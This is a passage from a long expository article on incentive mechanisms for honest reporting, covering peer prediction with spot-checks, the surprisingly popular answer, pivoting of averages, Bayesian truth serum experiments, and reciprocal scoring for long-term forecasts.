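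Another 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round, although they had no financial reason to. Only about 15% of players did so under the first payment rule, and about 20% under the third.

These results count against using peer prediction when people already know the answer and are willing to give it, but they are weaker evidence about ratings that take work. The players could see their candy without effort, so honesty was the easiest choice for those paid a flat fee. Someone paid a flat fee to test a camera might well skip the test. The players also faced the same partners for 20 or 30 rounds, which gave them time to coordinate. Gao and colleagues suggest shuffling the groups each round to prevent this. Kong and colleagues add that the instructions never told players that honesty was an equilibrium, which a real surveyor would have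 good reason to mention. The players who earned a flat fee also never saw anyone else's claims, so payment was not the only difference between them and the other players.

### Checking a few answers

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that no score can always give the highest reward for the signal that takes effort to obtain if it uses only the reports and works without knowledge of how raters' signals are related. Their running example is students who grade one another's essays and can see the length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance.

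The proof starts with two kinds of signal that the score can elicit, where graders earn at least as much for reporting the first as for reporting the second. The first could be an essay's formatting and the second its quality, because the designer sees only the reports and can't tell which signal they are about. The result is stronger if reading the essay takes effort and glancing at it doesn't. The two signals can then have exactly the same statistics, so the score pays the same for both, and every grader is better off reporting the formatting because it takes less work.

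Comparing silver cameras only with other silver cameras would remove the reward for reporting the color, as it did for brands, but raters may then use another feature the designer hasn't thought of.

The designer can avoid this problem by comparing some of the reports with a trusted evaluation. In a class, for example, a teaching assistant can grade a random sample of the essays. For the essays that nobody checks, the designer can either use a peer-prediction score or pay a fixed amount. Gao and colleagues prove that, if the aim is to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, none of the peer-prediction scores they examined needs fewer checks than the fixed payment, even though the scores use more information.

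The camera example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a trusted tester can always tell whether a camera is good, and the designer scores raters against the tester with the same kind of multi-task score. An honest rater matches the tester on 70% of cameras and would match on 50% by chance, so she averages 0.20 points per checked camera. A rater who reports the color averages zero. Suppose also that a rater needs 0.02 points to make up for the effort of trying a camera.

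With a fixed payment for unchecked cameras, honesty is worthwhile if 0.20 times the chance of a check exceeds 0.02. If the designer checks a little over 10% of the cameras, each rater should be honest whatever the others do. With a peer score for unchecked cameras, the group that reports the color earns 0.50 on each of those, while the honest group earns 0.08. The designer then has to check 71% of the cameras before honesty pays better. Multiplying all the payments by ten makes effort matter less, which lowers the share that must be checked to about 1% with the fixed payment, but only to 68% with the peer score.

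The peer score does harm here because it rewards raters for staying with the group. No rater has a reason to leave the color equilibrium unless the checks outweigh both that reward and the effort involved.

Gao and colleagues count only the checks and assume that the designer doesn't mind how much the raters earn, which is reasonable for grades or points but less so for money. Their comparison also depends on raters finding the best-paid equilibrium. If raters settled on honesty whenever it was an equilibrium, peer prediction would need no checks. The Halloween experiment suggests that people can't be relied on to settle on honesty, though it tested constant answers and not surface features. Fixed payments with occasional checks have some support from the classroom, where Wright, Leyton-Brown and a colleague found that a system of this type worked well with a large class over three years.

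A few checks can also influence more students if the designer arranges the students in layers, as in a design by Luca de Alfaro and others that Gao and colleagues describe. Teaching assistants check the top layer, and the designer scores each lower layer against the one above it. The students at the top should be honest because of the checks, those in the second layer because the top layer is honest, and so on down. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, as long as each student knows which layer they are in.

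### Warning signs in the reports

The designer can't detect these problems from the scores alone, because a high average score may simply mean that raters have found something easier to report. A small number of trusted checks gives a much clearer picture. Here are the figures for the camera example, with the tester who always recognizes a good camera:

| What the raters do | How often two raters agree about a camera | How often a rater agrees with the tester |
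|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 62.5% | 70% |
| Always say "h" | 100% | 50% |
| Swap "h" and "l" | 62.5% | 30% |
| Report the color | 100% | 50% |

Honest raters agree with a reliable tester more often than with one another, because the tester makes fewer mistakes. Raters who agree far more with one another than with the tester are probably reporting something else, or share a bias. Checking about a hundred cameras is usually enough to distinguish a 70% agreement rate from a 50% one, since chance would move the observed rate by only about five percentage points.

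The designer can spot some signs of dishonest strategies without verifying any reports. If a product's past ratings suggest that two honest buyers should agree about 62.5% of the time, 95% agreement is suspicious. Average payments above what honesty should earn are also suspicious, and they occurred under three of the four rules in the Halloween experiment. Agreement that grows from round to round may mean that raters are learning to coordinate, particularly if they can see one another's past reports. The designer can also try to predict the reports from features such as length, price or color. If those features predict the reports almost perfectly, the raters may not have looked at anything else.

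When honest answers take little effort, it is worth paying a small, randomly chosen group a flat fee to answer the same questions. If people paid by the peer-prediction score say "h" much more often than this group does, the score is probably making their answers worse.

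## Choosing the answer that is more common than people predicted

Honest answers can be wrong, so a designer may still have to decide which one to believe. Choosing the most common answer fails when most people share a mistake. The answers and predictions collected for the Bayesian truth serum can point to the right answer even when only a minority gives it.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the *surprisingly popular answer*, the one whose share of votes most exceeds the share people predicted for it. Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much better known, and most people say yes.

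Suppose that 80% say yes and expect 93% of people to agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg and that most people don't know this, so they predict that 88% will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 88% = 92%, which leaves 8% for "no". Since 20% actually say no, "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018) report in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* that when Prelec and colleagues asked whether Seattle is the capital of Washington state, 68% of people said yes, while the average prediction was that 89% would. "No" was therefore more common than predicted, and it is the correct answer, since the capital is Olympia. The rule can also select the majority answer. Most people correctly say that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and more people say so than predicted.

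### Why votes and confidence are not enough

Asking people how sure they are and giving confident votes more weight didn't help with the Philadelphia question, because people who said yes were about as confident as people who said no. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no formula using only votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even with perfectly rational respondents and an unlimited crowd.

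The paper models each vote as the toss of a coin whose bias depends on the truth. Everyone knows the bias and prior probability of each possible coin, but not which coin is in use. The numbers below are the paper's, chosen for illustration.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that it is the capital | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share who say "yes" if it is the capital | 20/21 | 2/3 |
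| Share who say "yes" if it is not | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Actual share who say "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say "no" | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction for "yes" | 81% | 42% |

The confidence figures come from Bayes' rule. For example, someone who says yes about Philadelphia believes she is right with probability (7/12 × 20/21) / (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3. Votes and confidence are the same for both cities, so any formula that uses only those must give the same answer for both and get one of them wrong. The predictions do differ between the cities. "Yes" gets fewer votes than predicted for Philadelphia and more than predicted for Columbia, so the rule gets both right.

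The same trick works for any set of votes and confidences. For any answer *a*, some prior would make *a* the right one. In this prior, the expected frequency of each signal is the observed share of people with that signal divided by the probability those people give to *a*, with the results rescaled to add up to one. If *a* is true, Bayes' rule multiplies each expected frequency by the same probability and rescales again, which gives the observed shares.

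### The theorem for two answers

For a question with two possible answers, Prelec and colleagues prove that the right answer gets a larger share of the votes than people predict on average, unless everyone votes for it. They assume an unlimited crowd of honest Bayesian respondents who share a prior and know how common each signal would be if either answer were true. They also assume that, given the right answer, one person's signal doesn't depend on another's. Each person votes for an answer if she thinks its probability is above some cutoff, such as 50%.

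The proof begins by showing that the right answer gets more votes than it would get if it were wrong. By Bayes' rule,

P(vote for *A* | *A* is true) / P(vote for *A* | *A* is false) = (odds of *A* according to those who vote for it) / (prior odds of *A*)

People who vote for *A* give it a probability above the cutoff, and people who vote against it give it one below. The prior probability is an average across the two groups, so it is lower than the probability *A* voters give, and the ratio is greater than one. In the Philadelphia example, "no" gets a third of the votes and would get only 1/21 if the city were the capital, so the ratio is 7. People who vote "no" give odds of 5 to 1 that they are right, and the prior odds were 5 to 7, so the right side of the equation is also 7.

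Each respondent then predicts a weighted average of these two shares, with her own beliefs as the weights. This average is lower than the actual share of votes for the right answer unless she is certain of the truth, in which case the two are equal. On average, respondents therefore underestimate the vote for the right answer and overestimate the vote for the wrong one.

The proof doesn't assume that anyone knows the answer. In the example, the rule picks the right answer even though nobody is more than 83% sure. The rule also works if respondents ignore the possibility that they are wrong and predict the vote shares they would expect if their own answer were right. Those who are right will then predict the shares correctly, and those who are wrong will still underestimate the share for the right answer.

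With three or more answers, several can do better than predicted at once. Prelec and colleagues then choose the answer *k* with the highest *prediction-normalized vote*:

*a*(*k*) × the sum over all answers *j* of P(*j* | *k*) / P(*k* | *j*)

Here *a*(*k*) is the share of votes for *k*, and P(*j* | *k*) is the average share that people who answered *k* predicted for *j*. For Philadelphia, the formula gives 2/3 × (1 + 1/5) = 0.8 for "yes" and 1/3 × (1 + 5) = 2 for "no". The second figure is 2.5 times the first. The probabilities that the two groups gave the truth have the same ratio, with 5/6 from people who said no and 1/3 from people who said yes. The formula thus selects the answer of the people who would be least surprised by the truth, who are also the people the truth serum pays most.

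Choosing the answer that is more common than people predicted can fail if the people who give the right answer a higher probability than anyone else does still vote for another answer. In one of the paper's examples, this group gives the right answer 45% and a wrong answer 55%, so it votes for the wrong one. The theorem for several answers therefore assumes that the people who vote for an answer give it a higher probability than anyone else does.

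### The original experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions with two possible answers.

| Questions | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 on state capitals, put to three groups | 51 MIT business students, 32 Princeton students, 33 people from MIT | 48% fewer errors than majority vote |
| 80 true-or-false trivia questions | 39 people on Mechanical Turk | 14% fewer errors than majority vote |
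| 80 skin lesions, benign or malignant | 25 dermatologists, who each judged 60 | Closest agreement with biopsies of the methods tested |
| 90 artworks, worth more or less than $30,000, put to two groups | 20 MIT graduate students, 20 art professionals | Closest agreement with market prices of the methods tested |

Agreement here means Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for matches expected by chance. Over all 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote.

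The comparison with confidence-weighted voting is less clear. The published article reports 24.2% fewer errors over 290 questions, but the three studies that asked about confidence contain only 210. *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018), a doctoral thesis that covers the same studies, reports 21.1% fewer errors over 210 questions, which is probably correct.

In the art questions, someone who didn't recognize a painting could reasonably guess that it was cheap, since most paintings are. But a vote counts this common knowledge again for every person who relies on it. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of calling it expensive, while a majority of the professionals would do so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by, in effect, lowering the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

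The state capital results also suggest that majority vote makes systematic errors. McCoy found that majority vote got some of the same states wrong in all three groups. The surprisingly popular rule also got a few wrong in each group, but different ones each time.

The rule helped least with trivia. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the trivia questions, compared with 22% of the questions in the other studies. If everyone predicts an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority answer. Baillon pointed out this weakness in an article published by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. People who find the prediction too hard may well give 50%, and more than half of the individual trivia predictions were within ten percentage points of 50%, compared with 19% of the art professionals' predictions.

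### Forecasts of games and elections

Somebody could already have known the answers to all of those questions. Lee and colleagues tried the rule on predicting the winners of the 256 regular-season games in the 2017 National Football League season. Each week they asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk to pick the winners, and they used the answers of those who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", an average of 18 people a week. They first reported that the rule got 174 games right, compared with 172.5 for a majority vote of the same people (a tie counts as half). After another researcher alerted them to a coding error, they published a corrigendum that lowered the rule's figure to 170, slightly below the majority vote. The rule did much worse when all participants were included.

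In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three more tests and registered their plans in advance. They also compared the crowds with FiveThirtyEight, a website that made statistical forecasts.

| Forecasters | Events | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 students | 216 football games | 53.9% right | 51.4% | 62.0% |
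| The students who did best on a football quiz | The same games | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 309 people on Mechanical Turk | 110 races in the 2018 US midterm elections | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| The 32 who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | The same races | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| The 116 with perfect scores on a politics quiz | The same races | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 111 people, many of them from online basketball and betting forums | 465 basketball games | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

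The rule beat majority vote in each group that a quiz had shown to be knowledgeable, but by at most seven events. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive.

Tests of this size can easily miss a real advantage. Prelec and colleagues simulated ideal Bayesian respondents who were each right 75% of the time. Majority vote was right 86% of the time, and the surprisingly popular rule was almost always right in large crowds. But with 30 respondents and 50 questions, the rule's advantage was statistically significant in only about 40% of the simulated studies. The sports results therefore don't show that the rule is useless for forecasting, though they give little reason to prefer it to a majority vote.

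There is also reason to expect less from the rule in football, where results depend partly on luck. When an answer gets more votes than predicted, the crowd's private information favors that answer. In the theorem, this is enough to identify the right answer, because the crowd's combined information settles the question. In a football game, everyone's combined information may still leave the outcome open. When the Cleveland Browns played the Pittsburgh Steelers, 22% of the forecasters picked the Browns, and the average prediction was that 20% would. The rule therefore chose the Browns, who lost. Even if the two-point difference reflected real information, that information might have improved the Browns' poor chances only slightly.

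### When the rule picks the wrong answer

The two-point gap may also have been meaningless. In a group of 18, one vote is more than five percentage points, so a single forecaster could have reversed the result. If nobody in the crowd has information about the truth, the gap between votes and predictions comes only from chance and from people's mistakes in predicting one another's votes, but the rule still picks an answer. Designers should distrust a small gap, especially in a small group.

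The rule can fail when the informed minority misjudges what everyone else believes. McCoy warns of the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to assume that others know what you know. Suppose the 20% who know about Harrisburg think it is common knowledge and predict that only 10% will say yes. The average prediction falls to 0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 10% = 76%. "Yes", with 80% of the votes, is now surprisingly popular, so the rule picks the wrong answer. With the other numbers unchanged, this happens whenever the informed group's average prediction for "yes" is below 28%.

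A minority can also have special information that is false. McCoy imagines a secret sect whose leader has told its members that the world will end tomorrow. They all say so in a survey, and their answer is surprisingly popular because nobody else expected it. The example violates the assumption that everyone knows how common each signal is.

McCoy suggests some ways to improve predictions, though the studies didn't test them. The designer could tell respondents who else is taking part and ask them to consider whether they are in the minority. Not asking about confidence first may also help, because people can confuse how sure they are with how many others will agree.

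### Rankings

Ranking questions have too many possible answers for the original method. Four countries can be ordered by population in 24 ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million, so people can't realistically predict what share of respondents will choose each order. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, tried asking people for their own ranking and the ranking they thought would be most common. They then applied the method to each pair of items. A predicted ranking doesn't include the percentages the method needs, so they substituted two numbers, chosen using 15 questions with known answers.

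In one experiment, 720 people on Mechanical Turk compared countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price, four at a time. On their own, people's rankings were about as inaccurate as random orderings, and so were their predictions of others' answers. Combining the two gave much smaller errors and beat standard voting rules that used three times as many votes. Asking for a top choice and a predicted ranking led to fewer errors than asking for a ranking and a predicted top choice.

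Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, extend the method to lists too long for one person to rank. In their experiment, 432 people saw five items at a time from lists of 36. One version uses votes and predictions to put each group of five in order, then merges these short rankings with an ordinary voting rule. *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024) develops the theory for crowds that contain experts and non-experts.

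*SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, pooling 12,384 responses from 1,152 people across both experiments. It measures accuracy by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. In one format, people picked their top three items out of five and predicted how the group would rank all five. The correlation with the true ranking was 0.85 or 0.92 with predictions, depending on the voting rule used to merge the responses, and 0.08 or 0.41 with votes alone.

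These gains probably overstate what a user would get. The same votes gave 0.08 under one voting rule and 0.41 under the other, which suggests that some of these rules work poorly on short lists, regardless of what the predictions add. The researchers also used the true ranking to choose which items to show together, always six places apart. Someone who doesn't know the true ranking can't do this, and items closer together in the ranking are harder to compare.

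### Correcting an average

When the answer is a number, people's predictions of others' answers can show how far the average is off. Suppose a large group estimates the cost of a bridge. Everyone has read a report that puts it at $100 million. Each person also has some private information, which averages out to the true cost, $140 million. If they all give the report and their private information equal weight, the average estimate is $120 million. Asking more people won't improve it, because they have all read the same report.

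Each person also predicts the average of the others' estimates. She knows that they have read the report, and her own estimate is her best guess of what their private information shows. The average prediction is therefore halfway between $100 million and $120 million, or $110 million. People expect others' estimates to be closer to the report than they are.

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, use this gap in a method they call *pivoting*. The simplest version, minimal pivoting, adds the gap to the average estimate. Here that gives 120 + (120 − 110) = $130 million, which halves the error. A designer who knew that people gave their private information a weight of one half could divide the gap by that weight and get 120 + 10/0.5 = $140 million, the true value. Minimal pivoting can be used without knowing the weight, and it is cautious because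 it treats the weight as 1.

Palley's doctoral dissertation, *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, concludes from three experiments that minimal pivoting can significantly outperform the plain average. In one experiment, people estimated a coin's bias, and Palley and Soll found that the correction tended to help most when the coin was nearly fair and less when it almost always landed on the same side. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a larger correction whose expected squared error is still smaller than the plain average's in all the settings the paper considers.

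McCoy built a statistical model that uses votes and predictions to calculate a probability for each answer, whereas the surprisingly popular rule only selects an answer. If the same people answer many questions, the model also estimates how much each of them knows, which can help to identify the experts.

### The rule needs honest reports

All these methods assume honest reports, but the surprisingly popular rule does not reward them. A respondent who wants an answer to win can predict that few people will choose it. Suppose ten people answer the Philadelphia question, eight say yes, and the average prediction is again 92%. If two of the eight want "yes" to win, they can predict 0% instead of the 93% they expect. The average prediction then falls to 73%, below the 80% who said yes, so "yes" becomes the surprisingly popular answer. In a majority vote, these two people could have influenced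 the result only through their own two votes.

Prelec and colleagues recommend using the Bayesian truth serum when manipulation is a concern, since answers to the same two questions can determine both the payments and the verdict. But someone with a stake in the verdict will still lie if the stake is worth more to them than the points they lose by lying. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, also reward informed minorities, but only for questions that will eventually have a known answer.

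The experiments provide little evidence about manipulation, because the respondents had nothing to gain from the method choosing a particular answer. Most received a flat fee or nothing. Some of the students answering questions about state capitals could win bonuses for accuracy, but the researchers could award these only because they already knew the capitals.

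## Running these methods with people

Even when a score makes honesty the best-paid strategy, respondents may not answer more honestly, because they may not understand the score or believe in it. To test whether it changes their answers, researchers need questions on which they can detect false answers.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, showed people lists of names, scientific terms and films and asked which they recognized. A third of the items were invented, such as a film called *School for Dogs*, and the researchers did not warn participants about them. Anyone who claimed to recognize an invented item was lying, careless or mistaken.

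In the first experiment, 133 people said whether they recognized each of 72 items and predicted how many others would claim to. The researchers told some of them that a scoring method invented by an MIT professor rewards honesty, and that the top-scoring third would get $25 each. They asked the rest to be honest and gave $25 each to a random third of them. In both groups, some people also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognize, which gave them a reason to lie.

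The second experiment, with 117 students and 60 items, raised this temptation to 25 cents an item. The students in the serum groups earned or lost $1.50 times their information score on each item and saw the result immediately. The table gives the share of invented items that people claimed to recognize.

| | Neither incentive | Paid to claim recognition | Truth serum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
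| First experiment | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The serum removed nearly all of the effect of paying people to exaggerate. People in the serum groups still claimed to recognize nearly as many real items as people with neither incentive, so they weren't just saying no to everything. In the first experiment, they also spent almost a minute longer on the questionnaire, which suggests that part of the improvement came from taking more care. Paying for honesty can't correct sincere mistakes, however. In the second experiment, 54% of those with only the serum payments claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", probably because they took it for "interjection".

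Weaver and Prelec also compared the serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. Both groups earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognize. The oath group claimed to recognize 52% of the invented items, and the serum group 21%. The experiment had no group without either incentive, so the oath may have helped a little.

In the last experiment, people voted on whether to give $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. When the vote was binding, 44% voted yes, compared with 76% when it was hypothetical. Adding the serum to the hypothetical vote brought this down to 47%. Each group had only about 30 people, and Lehmann describes a similar experiment by Barrage and Lee with a weaker result. There, 40% voted to donate when the vote was binding, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when it was hypothetical with the serum. Warning people that hypothetical answers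 tend to be too generous worked as well as the serum.

### Asking psychologists about their own misconduct

The best-known use of the serum is a survey about questionable research practices that Prelec and two colleagues published in 2012. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at major American universities and got 2,155 responses, a third of them incomplete. The survey listed ten practices, from leaving out some of a study's measurements to making up data. For each one, respondents said whether they had ever done it, then estimated what share of other psychologists had and what share of those would admit it.

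The survey was anonymous and the researchers couldn't pay people according to their scores, so they promised to donate to a charity of each respondent's choice. They told the serum group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by a scoring system published in *Science*, and linked to the article. They told the control group only that they would make a donation.

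| Practice | Admitted it in the control group | Admitted it in the serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Stopping data collection early because the hoped-for result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Reporting an unexpected finding as if it had been predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Deciding whether to exclude data after seeing how this changes the results | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
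| Leaving out some of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |

Only the increases for stopping early and for unexpected findings are statistically significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The rate for falsified data almost tripled, but so few people admitted to it that chance could explain the difference. Admissions tended to rise more for practices that respondents found harder to defend, as one would expect if people had been hiding them. This pattern is much weaker without the question on falsified data.

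The survey became famous mainly for its estimate that nearly one in ten psychologists had introduced false data into the scientific record. The admission rate for falsifying data was 1.7%. The researchers arrived at 9% by averaging that rate with two estimates based on what respondents believed about their colleagues.

Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, argue that several of the questions were ambiguous. A careful researcher who runs many extra checks could say yes to "failing to report all of a study's dependent measures", since no journal would print them all. They also object to treating the share of people who have ever done something as a measure of how often it happens. Nearly everyone has told a lie, but this doesn't mean most statements are lies.

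Fiedler and Schwarz reworded seven of the ten questions and surveyed 1,138 German psychologists, asking those who admitted to a practice how often they had used it. For example, 47% had at least once claimed to have predicted an unexpected finding, but the average across all respondents was only about 10% of findings. Fiedler and Schwarz also doubt that psychologists know much about their colleagues' habits. When they asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands what share of all hypothesis tests involved each practice, the answers nearly matched the share of psychologists who had admitted to it in the American survey, although these are very different quantities.

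These are good reasons to distrust the survey's estimates of how common misconduct is. They matter less for the comparison between the two groups, because both answered the same ambiguous questions.

Lehmann also objects that the serum guarantees honesty is best only if everyone else is honest. By asking how many guilty colleagues would confess, the researchers acknowledged that some respondents would lie. The incentive may still have worked, because a psychologist who has stopped a study early may expect more admissions than her colleagues predict, even if some of the guilty deny it. But the researchers told respondents that honesty paid best when they couldn't be sure that it did.

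### The score or the promise

These respondents knew only that somebody had promised to reward honesty, not how to calculate their score. Lehmann calls this approach the "intimidation method" and compares it to the bogus pipeline, an old technique in which psychologists connect people to a fake lie detector.

If people don't see any scores until they have finished, the formula can't affect their answers. The higher admission rates in the psychologists' survey must therefore come from the promise, or from having to think about the answers differently. The same is true of the donation vote. When Weaver and Prelec calculated the scores for the group that had no practice with the serum, "yes" scored 0.35 and "no" scored −0.10, so the formula gave the higher score to the answer that the promise had made less common.

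Frank, Cebrian and colleagues provide more evidence for this reading in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017). They asked 3,854 people on Mechanical Turk to toss a coin five times and report the results, and paid them a cent for each "heads". Honest reports should include about 50% tails. The control group reported 43%, while a group that was told about a truth-detecting algorithm from MIT and offered a 50-cent bonus for scoring in the top third reported 47%.

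The promise removed more than half of the apparent lying, but the theory behind the serum can't explain why. Everyone already knows how often an ordinary coin lands heads, so the serum gives people no reason to report their tosses honestly. Frank and colleagues did find that people who reported more heads also predicted more heads from others, but this may only mean that people who cheat expect others to cheat.

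Their next experiment tested the score and the promise separately. About 3,000 people rolled dice and earned more for reporting higher numbers. One group heard the promise, another heard it and also saw the current score beside each possible answer, and a control group had neither. Both serum groups were more honest than the control group. Showing the scores didn't significantly change the individual rolls people reported, although the totals for five rolls were somewhat closer to what honest reporting would produce. In a third experiment, people chose how much they wanted to be paid for a quiz. Seeing the scores led more people to ask for 80 cents, but nobody knows what the honest answers would have been. Higher pay without the serum didn't make people more honest in any of the three experiments.

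Weaver and Prelec also tried the reverse, using the score without the promise. They paid 27 people after each item but didn't explain the payments or ask for honesty. These participants claimed to recognize fewer invented items as the survey went on. In the final quarter, they made significantly fewer false claims than the earlier control group and about as few as the earlier serum group. So people can learn from the payments alone, but the group was very small and the scores were a fixed set from the previous experiment. Participants were learning from fixed payments that charged them for claiming to recognize unfamiliar names, rather than playing a game in which their scores depended on one another's answers.

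An experiment on Bayesian markets by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee is the best evidence that a payment rule can work without telling participants that honesty is best. Participants guessed which of two boxes of marbles was the "true" one, and could do an extra, unpaid task to see a marble from the true box. The researchers explained the payments in full. People paid through the market did the extra task more often than people on a flat fee, though less often than people paid for a correct guess. The experiment measured effort, which the payments were meant to encourage, so it is weaker evidence about whether people would admit to something embarrassing.

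The prediction questions and the larger payments could also change people's answers. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen separated these effects by dividing 706 people in Britain into four groups. One received a flat fee, one had the full serum, one had a chance of the same bonus for "quality" answers, and one made predictions but had no bonus. All four groups answered seven philosophical questions, such as whether torture is ever permissible. In an earlier study by Schoenegger, the serum had changed the answers to four of these questions. This time, the serum group didn't differ significantly from the flat-fee group on any of them, while the group that made predictions without a bonus differed on one.

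The study could have missed small effects. Its questions also gave people little reason to lie. In Weaver and Prelec's experiments, the serum made the most difference when people earned money by exaggerating, so it probably helps less in an ordinary opinion survey.

Lehmann concluded in 2024 that telling people honesty pays makes their answers slightly but consistently more accurate. Lehmann found the evidence for the mechanisms themselves "sparse and generally weak" and didn't recommend using them yet in science, policy or business. But in two studies, one of students grading one another's work and one of paid online workers, a version of the peer truth serum slightly improved the data when participants knew its basic features.

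The promise that honesty earns more can also be false. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, one group earned money for claiming to recognize items and was not told about the serum. When the researchers calculated this group's information scores, claims to recognize an invented item scored 0.23 on average, while honest denials scored 0.08. When enough people lie in the same direction, the serum can score lies higher than honest answers. Lehmann worries that respondents who discover this will stop trusting researchers' instructions.

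### Forecasts that will not resolve in time

A forecaster who estimates the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 can't wait until then to be paid. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed the serum for judgments in science and policy whose truth is unknowable. This forecast is effectively one of them, because it can't be checked in time to pay the forecaster. More recent work uses a simpler method called *reciprocal scoring*.

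The organizer divides forecasters into groups and pays each group according to how close its median forecast is to another group's. If one group's median is 4% and the other's is 6%, both earn more than if the second median were 10%. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* argues that if each group expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for all of them to settle on. The method can also handle questions whose answers will never be known, such as how many people would have died under a policy that no government adopted.

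Lehmann points out that this is output agreement between groups, and it has a similar weakness. A virologist with an unpublished result has an incentive to leave it out of her forecast if she doubts that anyone in the other group knows about it. Medians help somewhat, because a group's median is often more accurate than a typical member's forecast, and because whole groups find it harder to coordinate on a convenient number.

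*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. 1,284 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for studies, were given ten forecasting tasks. One group was paid for accuracy with a proper scoring rule, one had no such incentive, and one earned more for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record. The group predicting superforecasters was almost as accurate as the group paid for accuracy, and both were significantly more accurate than the group without an incentive. Those predicting superforecasters also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those paid for accuracy.

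This is a promising result, but the superforecasters weren't trying to predict the participants in return. They were paid separately for accuracy, so their forecasts were a good substitute for the truth. The experiment shows that people will work to predict a group they have reason to trust, but not what happens when two groups have only each other to predict. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters did predict each other's estimates of how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their estimates were fairly similar, but nobody can check whether they were right.

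*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed the method for forecasting threats to humanity's survival and for judging which explanations and policies are most useful. The Forecasting Research Institute used it in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025.

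That comparison can't settle whether reciprocal scoring produces accurate long-term forecasts, since the long-term questions are still open. It does show how the method could go wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts of language models' scores on three tests with what happened:

| Test | Probability that superforecasters gave the actual result | Probability that experts gave it |
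|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Someone who foresaw the MATH result but knew how skeptical the superforecasters were would have earned more under reciprocal scoring by predicting their 9.3% than by giving her own forecast. Paying for accuracy would have rewarded her for disagreeing with them. Reciprocal scoring is therefore safest when the other group is well informed and has a separate reason to be accurate, such as also answering short-term questions that will be scored against the truth.

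### Choices for a survey designer

The designer should first test the questions on a few people and ask them what they took each one to mean. An incentive for honesty does little if an innocent respondent and a guilty one can both truthfully answer yes. For sensitive behavior, asking how often it happened is more informative than asking whether it ever did.

A short explanation of the score seems to be enough. Weaver and Prelec told people that only they knew the true answer but that honest people score higher overall. They advised against giving the formula because it might confuse people or help them game the system. A more accurate explanation would be that honest answers tend to score higher when others are honest too. The promise is a lie unless the designer calculates the scores and pays by them. In a long survey, showing payments after each question can help people learn that exaggerating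 lowers their pay, but it can also help them coordinate, as players did in the Halloween experiment.

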